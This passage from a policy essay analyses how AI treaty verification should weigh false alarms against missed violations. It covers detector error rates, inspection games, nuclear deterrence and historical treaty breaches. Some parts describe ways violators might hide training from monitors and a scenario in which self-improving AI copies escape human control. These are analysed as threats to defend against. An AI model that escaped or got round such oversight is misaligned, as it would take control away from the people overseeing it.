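Rival governments are unlikely to agree on a prior or on the size of the two losses, so they may not be able to agree on an action threshold. They could instead decide how many false alarms to tolerate and then choose the test that catches the most violations at that rate. Nuclear material accounting works this way, with an IAEA limit of 5% on false alarms. Statisticians have worked out the best possible test for a given false-alarm rate, so designers can compare their own tests with it. On simulated data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, Kimpson and colleagues' method detects at least 96% of undisguised training runs from a single five-minute reading, which is within four percentage points of the best possible test's detection rate.

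Negotiators can write a false-alarm rate into a treaty, and both sides can check it at sites they know to be complying. But the rate doesn't determine what to do after an alarm. Suppose a treaty called for a restart after any alarm from the test with 90% detection and 5% false alarms. If the prior probability of a violation is 5%, restarting makes sense only if missing a violation is at least slightly worse than a false alarm. A government that thought a missed violation was no worse would be promising to act against its own interests.

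The right rate also depends on who uses the test and what they do with an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector that gives a probability of training, so its users can choose the threshold for an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and a cloud company to set a higher one, to avoid troubling legitimate customers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, say they prefer some unneeded inspections to a missed training run. Their method marks a job for inspection if any one of its total computing, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines is high enough for training. This is reasonable when an alarm leads only to an inspection and few companies can afford to train the largest models, but it would be reckless if an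 alarm led straight to a restart.

### Measured error rates

Researchers have begun to measure error rates for tests on known chips. The table gives the main results, which are not directly comparable because the tests use different observation periods.

| Test | What the inspectors observe | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip's own counters, on nine chip models | 98.9% of training runs | 3.06% |
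| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip, for five seconds | 97% accuracy across training, running models and other work | included in the accuracy figure |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip, compared with recordings of declared work | at least 99.9% of five-second readings | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a whole data centre | at least 96% of undisguised runs | 1%, set in advance |

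If the prior probability of hidden training is 5%, an alarm from Rahman and Tajdari's detector would raise it to 63%. Detection fell to 43% for the hardest disguise when that kind was new to the detector. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, an alarm would still raise the probability to 42%, but a clear result would lower it only to 3%. Disguise therefore reduces the reassurance a government can take from a clear result more than it weakens an alarm as grounds for suspicion.

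Kimpson's method needs no examples of forbidden work. Inspectors record the chip's current while it does its declared work, and the monitor sounds an alarm when the current later looks different. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless change of plan. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but is not itself a finding of violation.

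Over 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor gave one false alarm. That is very good for one chip, but the same rate on 100,000 chips, each monitored separately, would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips. The test also included less than half an hour of generating text. The monitor gave no false alarms in that time, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to six an hour.

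A low false-alarm rate can also be a sign that a monitor has stopped working. In one of Kimpson's trials, inspectors' recordings covered only part of the declared work, and the monitor gave no false alarms but missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. Inspectors can guard against this by occasionally running known training on the chip to see whether the alarm sounds, but that training has to resemble what a violator might hide.

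*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates the maximum amount of hidden computing consistent with a given power reading. Governments could compare this limit with the amount needed for a breakout and ignore discrepancies too small to allow one.

None of these measurements helps with a covert project whose chips the inspectors have never seen. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, including some aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are. For covert projects, governments would have to guess the prior and both error rates.

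### When the violator adapts

A state decides whether to cheat partly by considering how its rivals will respond, so the prior probability of a violation depends partly on the response it expects. The analysis so far has treated that prior as fixed, as it would be for a disease. Inspection games model this situation mathematically by assuming that the violator knows the inspectors' methods and chooses its best reply. Gan's model is an inspection game, and adding false alarms to it changes the results in two ways.

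False alarms make deterrence harder, because a state that expects to face an accusation anyway gains less by complying. Let f be the chance that a false alarm ends the agreement for a complying state, and q the chance that a violation meets a response in time. With Gan's payoffs, complying is worth 2.5 − 1.5f and cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q. A state will comply only if

q ≥ (0.7 + 1.5f) / 2.2

Without false alarms, this gives the familiar 32%. If f is 5%, the figure rises to 35%. The chance of a false alarm in a year of monthly reviews is 46%, and using that for f raises the figure to 63%.

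The other difficulty is that successful deterrence makes alarms less believable. If the rival never cheats, every alarm is false, and a government that knows this has no reason to act. But if the government ignores alarms, the rival has good reason to cheat. With the test that detects 90% of violations and has a 5% false alarm rate, and leaving aside the outcome in which both sides race, the two reach a balance when the rival cheats 17% of the time and the government acts on 37% of alarms. At a 17% prior, one alarm raises the probability of cheating to 79%, the government's threshold for acting, so it is indifferent between restarting and waiting.

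If the government values the rival's victory at −3, the rival cheats only 2% of the time, but the government still acts on 37% of alarms. Fearing a missed violation more doesn't make the government respond more often, because the rival knows that little suspicion would provoke a restart and so cheats less. This assumes that each side knows the other's values and calculates correctly, which real governments often fail to do.

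The government could do better by committing in advance to act on slightly more than 37% of alarms, whatever it believes at the time. The rival would then always comply. But to keep its word, the government would have to restart after some alarms that it had good reason to think were false. With monthly reviews, it would have about a 20% chance of ending a sound agreement within a year.

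## The case that a missed violation is the worse error

A government that wrongly accuses a complying state can, at least in principle, admit the mistake and return to the agreement. Many people who worry about advanced AI think a government that misses a real violation would get no second chance. Their argument has four steps:

1. A secret AI project could finish before other governments found it and responded.
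2. The project would give its owner a decisive lead, or produce a system that escaped human control.
3. Nobody could reverse either outcome.
4. Governments should therefore act on weak evidence of a violation.

### Fear of a rival and fear of the machine

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. The "extinction" camp expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. These two camps largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its builders could control it. The third camp expects AI to replace much human work without letting one state prevail over the rest or wiping anybody out, so its members would reject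 the argument's second step.

The first two camps fear a missed violation for different reasons. One fears that the violator would dominate everyone else, a prospect that gives a hostile state a strong motive to cheat. The other fears an uncontrolled system, which would harm the violator too. In that case, a friendly state's secret project would be as alarming as an enemy's, and threats would deter less, because only a state that had misjudged the danger would cheat.

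The best-known advocate of the dominance view is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI, and threatens its rivals' survival if it keeps control. MIRI's researchers mainly fear extinction.

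Few of these people defend all four steps. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race and negotiate afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium would fail because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They propose that states threaten to sabotage dangerous projects instead. MIRI comes closest to defending all four steps. Some of its researchers expect that leaders who shared their fears would require countries to prove they were complying, and would destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that could not.

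### Whether a secret project could finish first

Wasil and colleagues want monitors to find a violation before the violator gains any meaningful advantage in AI, which is a stricter standard than Nitze's test. They also list ways a violator might evade the monitors, such as building a data centre inside a power plant or hiding its heat by pumping it into a large body of water.

The main objection is that a project with few chips may need years, which gives other governments many chances to notice it. Under the AI Futures Project's best guess about compute, a covert project would take about 14 years. If governments had a constant 10% chance of finding it each year, they would find it within that time in 77% of cases. At the same annual rate, they would have a 0.4% chance of finding a breakout that took two weeks. A constant rate overstates their chances over a long project, since a site that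 has escaped notice for ten years is probably well hidden.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a better algorithm might make the 14 years much shorter. They can also point to open breakout, where a violator doesn't need to hide for long. Other governments might notice within days and still respond too slowly. The argument's first step is therefore fairly weak for a small hidden project using known methods, and much stronger for a state that already has a huge stock of licensed chips.

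### Where the idea of a decisive lead came from

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and it influenced Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* credits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with introducing the exact term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological or other advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely.

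A decisive strategic advantage is a demanding standard. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than being able to destroy it, because a dominant power may have to be safe from every present and future attack. Pimpale makes the term easier to apply by asking whether an actor could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and whether it might plausibly be willing to do so. For example, a weapon that kills 99% of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never use it.

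The American nuclear monopoly shows why willingness matters. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own, but the United States never did, and it didn't come to dominate the world. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argues that a ruthless America could have done so in those years. Another doubts it, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

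The size of the lead needed also depends on who holds it. Another reader in the same discussion disputes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a 10,000-fold increase would still give the team only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He concluded that very fast changes could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI is exceptional. A state that breaks an AI treaty starts with far more than a billion dollars. China produces about a sixth of world output and already has an army, so it would need a much smaller increase in productivity.

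### A lead of months against nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner argues that during a fast takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he adds that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents, because better sensors would find an enemy's missiles and submarines, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

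Nuclear weapons limit how far a stronger state can push a weaker one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate terms to Russia on anything Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. This limit depends on the weaker state's "second-strike capability", its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its enemies in other ways while their nuclear deterrents survive, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance as well. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

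Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will let a country defeat an enemy's second strike, its nuclear retaliation after an attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they describe three ways to do it: destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, cut the links between its leaders and its forces, or shoot down the missiles it launches. Each is hard for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed.

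The attacker also has to succeed against everything at once. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it will destroy all ten only 60% of the time. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, it would need a 99.9% chance against each. Winter-Levy says a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also can't rehearse, because a trial attack on an enemy's command network could look like the start of a real one. The defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys and drive its missile trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

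That calculation helps the defender by assuming that each submarine is detected independently. A sensor that made the oceans transparent would reveal all ten together. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. The field would then have made a century of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve new American missile submarines had first deployed. Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff could change the conclusion, since the defender's countermeasures take time too.

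*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost has protected nuclear deterrents more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country by the mid-2030s. That country could then afford large constellations of radar satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would need smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order it.

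The figures don't quite support so large a change. In Pimpale's example the interceptor falls to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. The saving also looks smaller in the accounts of two rocket companies, which Pimpale uses to show how much of the work AI could automate. Research and administration make up about half to two thirds of their spending. If AI did all of this for free, costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of their present level, a two- to threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require production to become 68% to 80% cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to think it could, since a satellite part that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But this is a forecast about factories and supply chains as much as about AI.

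A leader would also need extraordinary confidence to order such an attack. Even 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do enormous damage to the United States if it survived, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. A lead of months might produce a plan that an AI rated 95% likely to succeed, but it is hard to imagine many presidents accepting those odds.

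### From a hidden model to usable power

A successful secret AI project would leave its owner with a model on hidden chips. The owner would still have to turn the model into power over other countries, and most of the ways to do that are visible. Nobody can launch thousands of radar satellites or fill orbit with interceptors in secret. If governments missed the violation at the data centre, they would often get another chance to notice when the owner began building such systems.

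History suggests this stage can be slow. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, notes that German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. Wu also argues that rivals need less time than the leader, because they only have to build something good enough to resist. That seems right for nuclear deterrence, where a few surviving missiles are enough, but less obviously so for cyberattacks.

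Cyberattacks are the main exception to the need for visible construction. A program that breaks into enemy networks needs no factory, and its value depends on the enemy not knowing about it. A violator might use one to blind its rivals or delay their response while it built everything else in the open. This route to dominance leaves inspectors the least to see, though it is narrower than building a new arsenal, and nuclear command systems are among a state's best-defended networks.

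Leaks could also shrink the lead. In an ordinary race, rivals learn from what the leader sells and publishes, and they hire away its staff. Leaks are less of a threat to a covert project's lead, because the project doesn't sell or publish anything and its rivals may not even know there is something to steal. But a covert project under Plan A would take most of its methods from public research, so its rivals would have those methods too and lack only its own discoveries.

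In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue more broadly that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change, rather than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a state that secretly got a year ahead in AI might be much less than a year ahead in usable military power.

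One reply is that a government in a hurry can suspend rules it would apply to a drug company, and can order its army to adopt a weapon without the usual tests. But armies are slow organisations too. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared them to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. A stronger reply is that a superintelligence might do the planning, procurement and training itself, so that people caused less delay. Nobody has evidence for that yet, since no such system exists, and Kapoor and colleagues would say that it assumes what is in dispute.

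The argument that a covert project would gain a decisive lead looks weak if the project makes only a modest advance. It is much stronger if takeoff is so abrupt that the violator has technology its rivals can't recognise, let alone counter. It's hard to judge a lead by its length in months alone. Six months might produce better drones during a slow takeoff, but more progress than the previous twenty years at the end of a fast one.

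### If nobody controls the system

Most of these objections assume that the violator is trying to rule other countries and would prefer to survive. They are weaker against the fear of an uncontrolled AI system. Surviving submarines deter a government because it doesn't want to lose its cities, but an AI might not care about any city. It might also do irreparable harm without being able to dominate the world, which is harder.

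Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers might lose control of AI. A developer builds one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and makes 10,000 copies of it. The copies design their successors, which design the next generation. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year, and people would struggle to check each new system before it built the next. Developers couldn't safely practise the later stages either. Hendrycks and colleagues consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if someone starts this process at full speed.

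A covert project would move more slowly, because running 10,000 copies of a large model takes many chips. That would give its staff more time to notice that something is wrong. But they couldn't ask outside researchers for help, and they would know that discovery might bring an attack at any moment. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

A government might run a project that could kill its own people because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. It might also accept the risk because losing to its rival seems worse, like those who said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk above 10%, more than 30,000 times as high.

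If one accepts that an uncontrolled system is likely, it is the better reason to worry about missed violations, because it could cause disaster without the violator defeating anyone's navy or even wanting to. But people who doubt that AI will transform the world so abruptly will doubt both fears, so the two routes to disaster support the second step less than two independent routes would.

### Whether anyone could undo it

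Human extinction is irreversible. Whether one state's dominance over all others could be reversed depends on how complete its power is. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government unshakable. Amadori and colleagues point out that the winner of an AI race might not remain internally stable, so a dominant state could conceivably fall apart even without a rival.

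Pimpale's definition of a decisive advantage includes the ability to stop everyone else from catching up, so the third step follows almost automatically from the second. If rivals could recover, the lead was never decisive. Most missed violations would probably lead to less than a decisive advantage. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider what the United States would lose if China won the race while nuclear deterrence held. The United States could no longer expect to win proxy wars or stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend its own territory. That would be a very serious defeat, but a country might recover from it over a few decades.

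Governments have mistaken a survivable loss for an unbearable one before. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have deterred each other since.

### How little evidence would be enough

The fourth step follows from the action threshold, which falls as the loss from a missed violation grows relative to the loss from a false alarm. If a missed violation means extinction, one can easily argue that it is thousands or millions of times worse than a false alarm.

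The table applies this to a government that initially puts the chance of a violation at 5% and uses the test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column gives the number of independent tests that must find nothing before the government should hold back.

| Loss from a missed violation, compared with a false alarm | Action threshold | Clear results needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | none |
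| 100 times | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 2 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 5 |

If a missed violation is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the government should respond even after an inspection that found nothing, because one clear result lowers the estimated chance of a violation only to 0.55%. It should also be willing to make up to 1,000 mistaken responses to stop one real violation. If the ratio is a million, it needs five clear results before it can hold off, and there may be no country with five truly independent tests, since all of them might miss the same hidden site. As the assumed loss grows without limit, the threshold for responding approaches zero, and almost any rumour is enough to justify a response. A state that expected a response on such weak evidence would have little reason to comply.

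A conclusion this extreme suggests that something is wrong with the inputs. One mistake is to count the whole disaster as the loss from waiting, when only the part that a response would prevent belongs there. Suppose, for illustration, that a real covert project has a 10% chance of finishing, that its success would be disastrous half the time, and that a response would stop it 30% of the time. Responding then prevents 1.5% of the disaster on average. If the disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the loss from waiting is 15 times as bad, and the threshold for responding is about 6% instead of 0.1%. The doubts about the first two steps remain even when the stakes are high.

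A false alarm can also be disastrous. Suppose that bombing a rival's data centres carries a 1% chance of a war as terrible as the disaster the bombing is meant to prevent. The attack then causes expected harm equal to 1% of the disaster whether or not the rival is cheating, and prevents expected harm equal to 1.5% of it if the rival is. Attacking makes sense only if the probability of a violation is above two thirds. This threshold is the same however bad the disaster is, because the war is assumed to be equally bad.

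Neither correction shows that the threshold should always be high. It would stay low if the response carried little risk of war, or if the violator's project were much more likely to be both real and dangerous. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because it can live with the result, but a much stronger reason if they arrive suddenly and bring decisive power. Justifying a low threshold therefore requires evidence that takeoff would be abrupt, however large the feared loss.

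### Two violations that went on for years

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts. The convention took effect in March 1975. It banned developing and stockpiling germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. By then the Soviet Union had already begun to expand its germ weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

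Other governments had an early warning in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments got a convincing account from inside only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. The detection delay was therefore more than 14 years from the day the convention took effect. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

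Iraq promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. During the 1980s it secretly tried several ways of enriching uranium, including an electromagnetic method that American scientists had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear centre, checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. They had no access to the nearby buildings where some of the secret work went on. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, but inspectors who arrived after the war found more than 20.

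Iraq had not finished a bomb, and inspectors found no sign that it had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable uranium in its own plants. After invading Kuwait in 1990, however, it started preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel, which might have been enough for one bomb, until the war interrupted the work. Governments had missed the programme for most of a decade, and they found it because Iraq had started and lost an unrelated war.

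Both cases support the first step of the argument, because large programmes with thousands of staff stayed hidden, or at least unproven, for many years. The cases are less useful as a forecast for AI, because the biological convention had no inspectors and the inspectors in Iraq looked only at declared sites, while the proposed AI agreements would also search for hidden chips. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked states to accept stronger rules that help it look for undeclared work.

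The cases provide much less evidence about a decisive lead. The Soviet programme met its own goals but did not enable the country to dominate its rivals, who could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The people it is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. Iraq's programme might have changed the Middle East if it had run for a few more years, but a handful of bombs would not have let Iraq rule the world. This can reassure people who think AI will resemble earlier weapons, but those who expect superintelligence to be different in kind can accept all of it and remain just as worried.

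The Soviet and Iraqi cases also give little support to the idea that governments should have acted on weaker evidence. Western officials suspected the Soviet germ weapons programme from 1979, but attacking a nuclear superpower would have been far worse than leaving the programme alone. Israel did act early against Iraq, bombing the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, before it had started running, and Iraq's secret enrichment programme grew in the following years.

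## The case that a false alarm is the worse error

Iraq did have a reactor at Osirak and did want a bomb, but governments have also acted on threats that did not exist. They have armed themselves against nonexistent missiles, and invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons it no longer had. People who fear this kind of mistake in an AI agreement can argue that ambiguous signs will be common, because permitted and forbidden AI work use the same chips and staff. An accusation based on such a sign can end a young agreement, and the race that follows will be more dangerous than the one the agreement stopped. On this view, governments should demand strong evidence before they respond.

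### The same chips and the same people

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Instead of a complete ban, the two countries signed a treaty later that year that left underground tests legal.

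In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) takes this episode as a warning for AI. A missile silo is large and immobile and has one use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. An AI data centre is as conspicuous as a silo but almost as versatile as a fermenter. The same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Staff are just as hard to classify. Most proposals for a pause let safety research continue, and safety researchers also train models, modify them and test what they can do. An inspector who watches a hundred engineers train a model may not be able to tell whether they are making it safer or more capable, and they may be doing both. Better algorithms might also let a developer stay within the compute limit and still produce a system that the limit was supposed to prevent. A rival that saw only the result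 could reasonably suspect a hidden training run.

The possibility of deception makes innocent explanations harder to accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the verification system. Inspectors who expect that can't dismiss an odd power reading just because the operator has a plausible explanation.

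Better verification may not remove the ambiguity. American officials in the Cold War wanted systems to give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. O'Neill (1991) uses a simple model to show that a system can deter violations better and avoid more false alarms while giving more ambiguous evidence. A suspicious result is more believable when it comes from a reliable system, but a state facing such a system is also less likely to have cheated, so the result can still be ambiguous.

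How often ambiguous signs appear depends on what the agreement permits. Under MIRI's draft, an unmonitored cluster of more than 16 H100s is already a breach, whatever its owner uses it for. Plan A would fill licensed data centres with millions of chips and let companies do AI research on them, so the early stages of an open breakout could look much like permitted work. A covert project would also leave ambiguous traces, such as missing chips or unexplained power use, but a secret building with 500,000 chips would be hard to explain once inspectors had found it.

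### How an accusation can start a race

Two states can end up in a conflict that neither wants. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains this with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate, or a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to cooperate will chase a rabbit instead. States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. A British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the Persian-Afghan border shows how easily planners overlook cooperation. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

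States also misjudge how they look to others. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that only a country planning aggression had reason to object to the NATO treaty. A government that applied this reasoning to an AI agreement would see guilt if a rival refused an inspection, even if the rival was only protecting military secrets.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model how a single mistake can lead to permanent conflict. Two countries interact repeatedly and take turns to move first. Each is either normal, meaning that it prefers peace, or bad, meaning that it always acts with hostility. A normal country gets 1 from peace, 0 from mutual hostility and −l if it acts peacefully while the other is hostile. With probability π, a country misreads a peaceful act as a hostile one. It follows from these payoffs that a normal country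 should open with a peaceful act only if it puts the probability that the other is bad below

(1 − π(1 + l)) / ((1 + l)(1 − π))

Suppose that l is 4 and that a normal country gets 0.5 from acting with hostility towards a peaceful one. Suppose also that each country misreads 5% of peaceful acts and initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is bad. The limit is then 16%, so both countries start peacefully. Country A makes the first move and B misreads it. B now puts the chance that A is bad at 51%, which is above the limit, so it acts with hostility on its turn. A allows for the possibility that B misread its move, or that it has just misread B's, but still raises its estimate that B is bad from 5% to 35%. That is also above the limit, so A becomes hostile too, and neither country tries peace again even though both are normal.

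More accurate monitoring makes this trap less common but harder to escape. If each country misread only 1% of peaceful acts, A would be less likely to attribute B's hostility to an error, and its estimate would rise to 73%.

If both countries can see the misreading, however, A understands why B is hostile and goes on acting peacefully until B reads it correctly. In this version, two normal countries always reach a lasting peace eventually. The danger therefore comes largely from the accused not knowing what the accuser saw. Governments often withhold this evidence because publishing it might expose a spy or a satellite's abilities.

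In the model, mistakes are also most dangerous early in an agreement, before a country has shown that it is normal. A bad country never acts peacefully, so one peaceful act that the other side reads correctly is enough proof. That assumption is too optimistic for AI, because a violator would comply at its declared sites while cheating elsewhere. A year of clean inspections should therefore reassure its rival only partly.

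An older result shows that conflict can break out even when everybody knows that nobody has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that secretly agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and a low price may result from cheating or from weak demand. To discourage cheating, all the firms start a price war, raising output for a fixed period, whenever the price falls below a certain level. The threat keeps every firm from cheating, so price wars start only when demand falls. The firms still have to fight them, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

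In arms control, an inspection result takes the place of the price. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) treats verification as a two-player game in which the evidence about one player's compliance is noisy. Suppose that two governments review an AI agreement every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each review, and suspend it for 12 months after each alarm. Even if neither cheated, they would cooperate for an average of 20 months and then race for 12, spending 38% of their time racing. Suspending the agreement for only six months would reduce this to 23%, but would also deter cheating less.

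Firms can return to their agreement after a price war in roughly the same condition as before. Two countries that raced for 12 months would have more capable models at the end, and might have lost control of one. An AI agreement that relied on this kind of punishment might survive at most one suspension.

An alarm can also make each side fear that the other will leave first. Aarne and Petrie point out that members may find it easier to defect suddenly if an agreement verifies compliance but has no technology to prevent violations. If the leading states thought sudden defection plausible, they would have a reason to race before they had confirmed a violation.

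These models leave out most of diplomacy. Real governments can ask for an explanation, offer a visit or overlook a minor breach, and the accused can volunteer evidence. An accusation is therefore much less likely to end an agreement if the accuser hasn't yet acted on it.

### What a lost agreement would cost

Gan's simulation gives the most detailed estimate of how much more dangerous a race would be than a pause. In it, using a capable model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. Safety research reduces both risks. A year of it at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. A pause lets safety research build up before developers take the most dangerous steps.

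If both countries race from the start, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If they complete a 36-month pause and then restart, it is 2.3%. A false alarm that ended the pause early, with no return, would leave them somewhere between the two:

| When both countries restart | Chance of catastrophe | Added risk compared with a full pause |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 80% | 78 points |
| After 12 months | 27% | 25 points |
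| After 24 months | 7% | 5 points |
| After 36 months | 2.3% | none |

By these figures, a false alarm in the first weeks would do about 16 times as much harm as one after two years. This is a problem because inspectors will have the least experience of normal activity when the agreement is new.

The table depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to complete takeoff also ends the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. If the other country's project runs to completion instead, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause rises from 7% to 79%. A false alarm would then end an agreement that left most of the danger in place. The table also depends on the starting risk. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe for a single developer going at full speed. If that figure is 25% instead, the race carries a 28% risk, so a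 false alarm could add at most 28 percentage points.

Gan's figures show that the later race would be less dangerous than the one the agreement stopped, because the countries would have done more safety research by then. The argument that it would be more dangerous rests on the compute overhang. In Gan's equations, training a stronger model is equally risky whether it takes a day or a year, if developers know the same amount about safety. Forethought's critique of Plan A assumes that speed is itself dangerous, and by its arithmetic a year-long intelligence explosion would shrink to about two weeks by 2033.

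The later race is therefore likely to be worse than the original only if the agreement lets chips accumulate and the extra speed outweighs the extra safety research. Under a freeze on chips, the later race would probably be safer. This weakens the argument somewhat, but a false alarm still does great harm if a race is much more dangerous than a pause that holds.

The simulation also suggests that a missed violation might do less harm than many people fear. If the leader stays paused for 12 months while its rival races, and then restarts, the chance of catastrophe is 29%, only two percentage points higher than if both had paused. The rival spends most of that time catching up and does not reach the dangerous last part of takeoff. A government that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would do better to ignore a real violation for a year than to respond by racing from the first day. The comparison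 doesn't cover who ends up in control, and it would be of little use to two countries that started out equal.

### Why a short breakout time raises the cost of both errors

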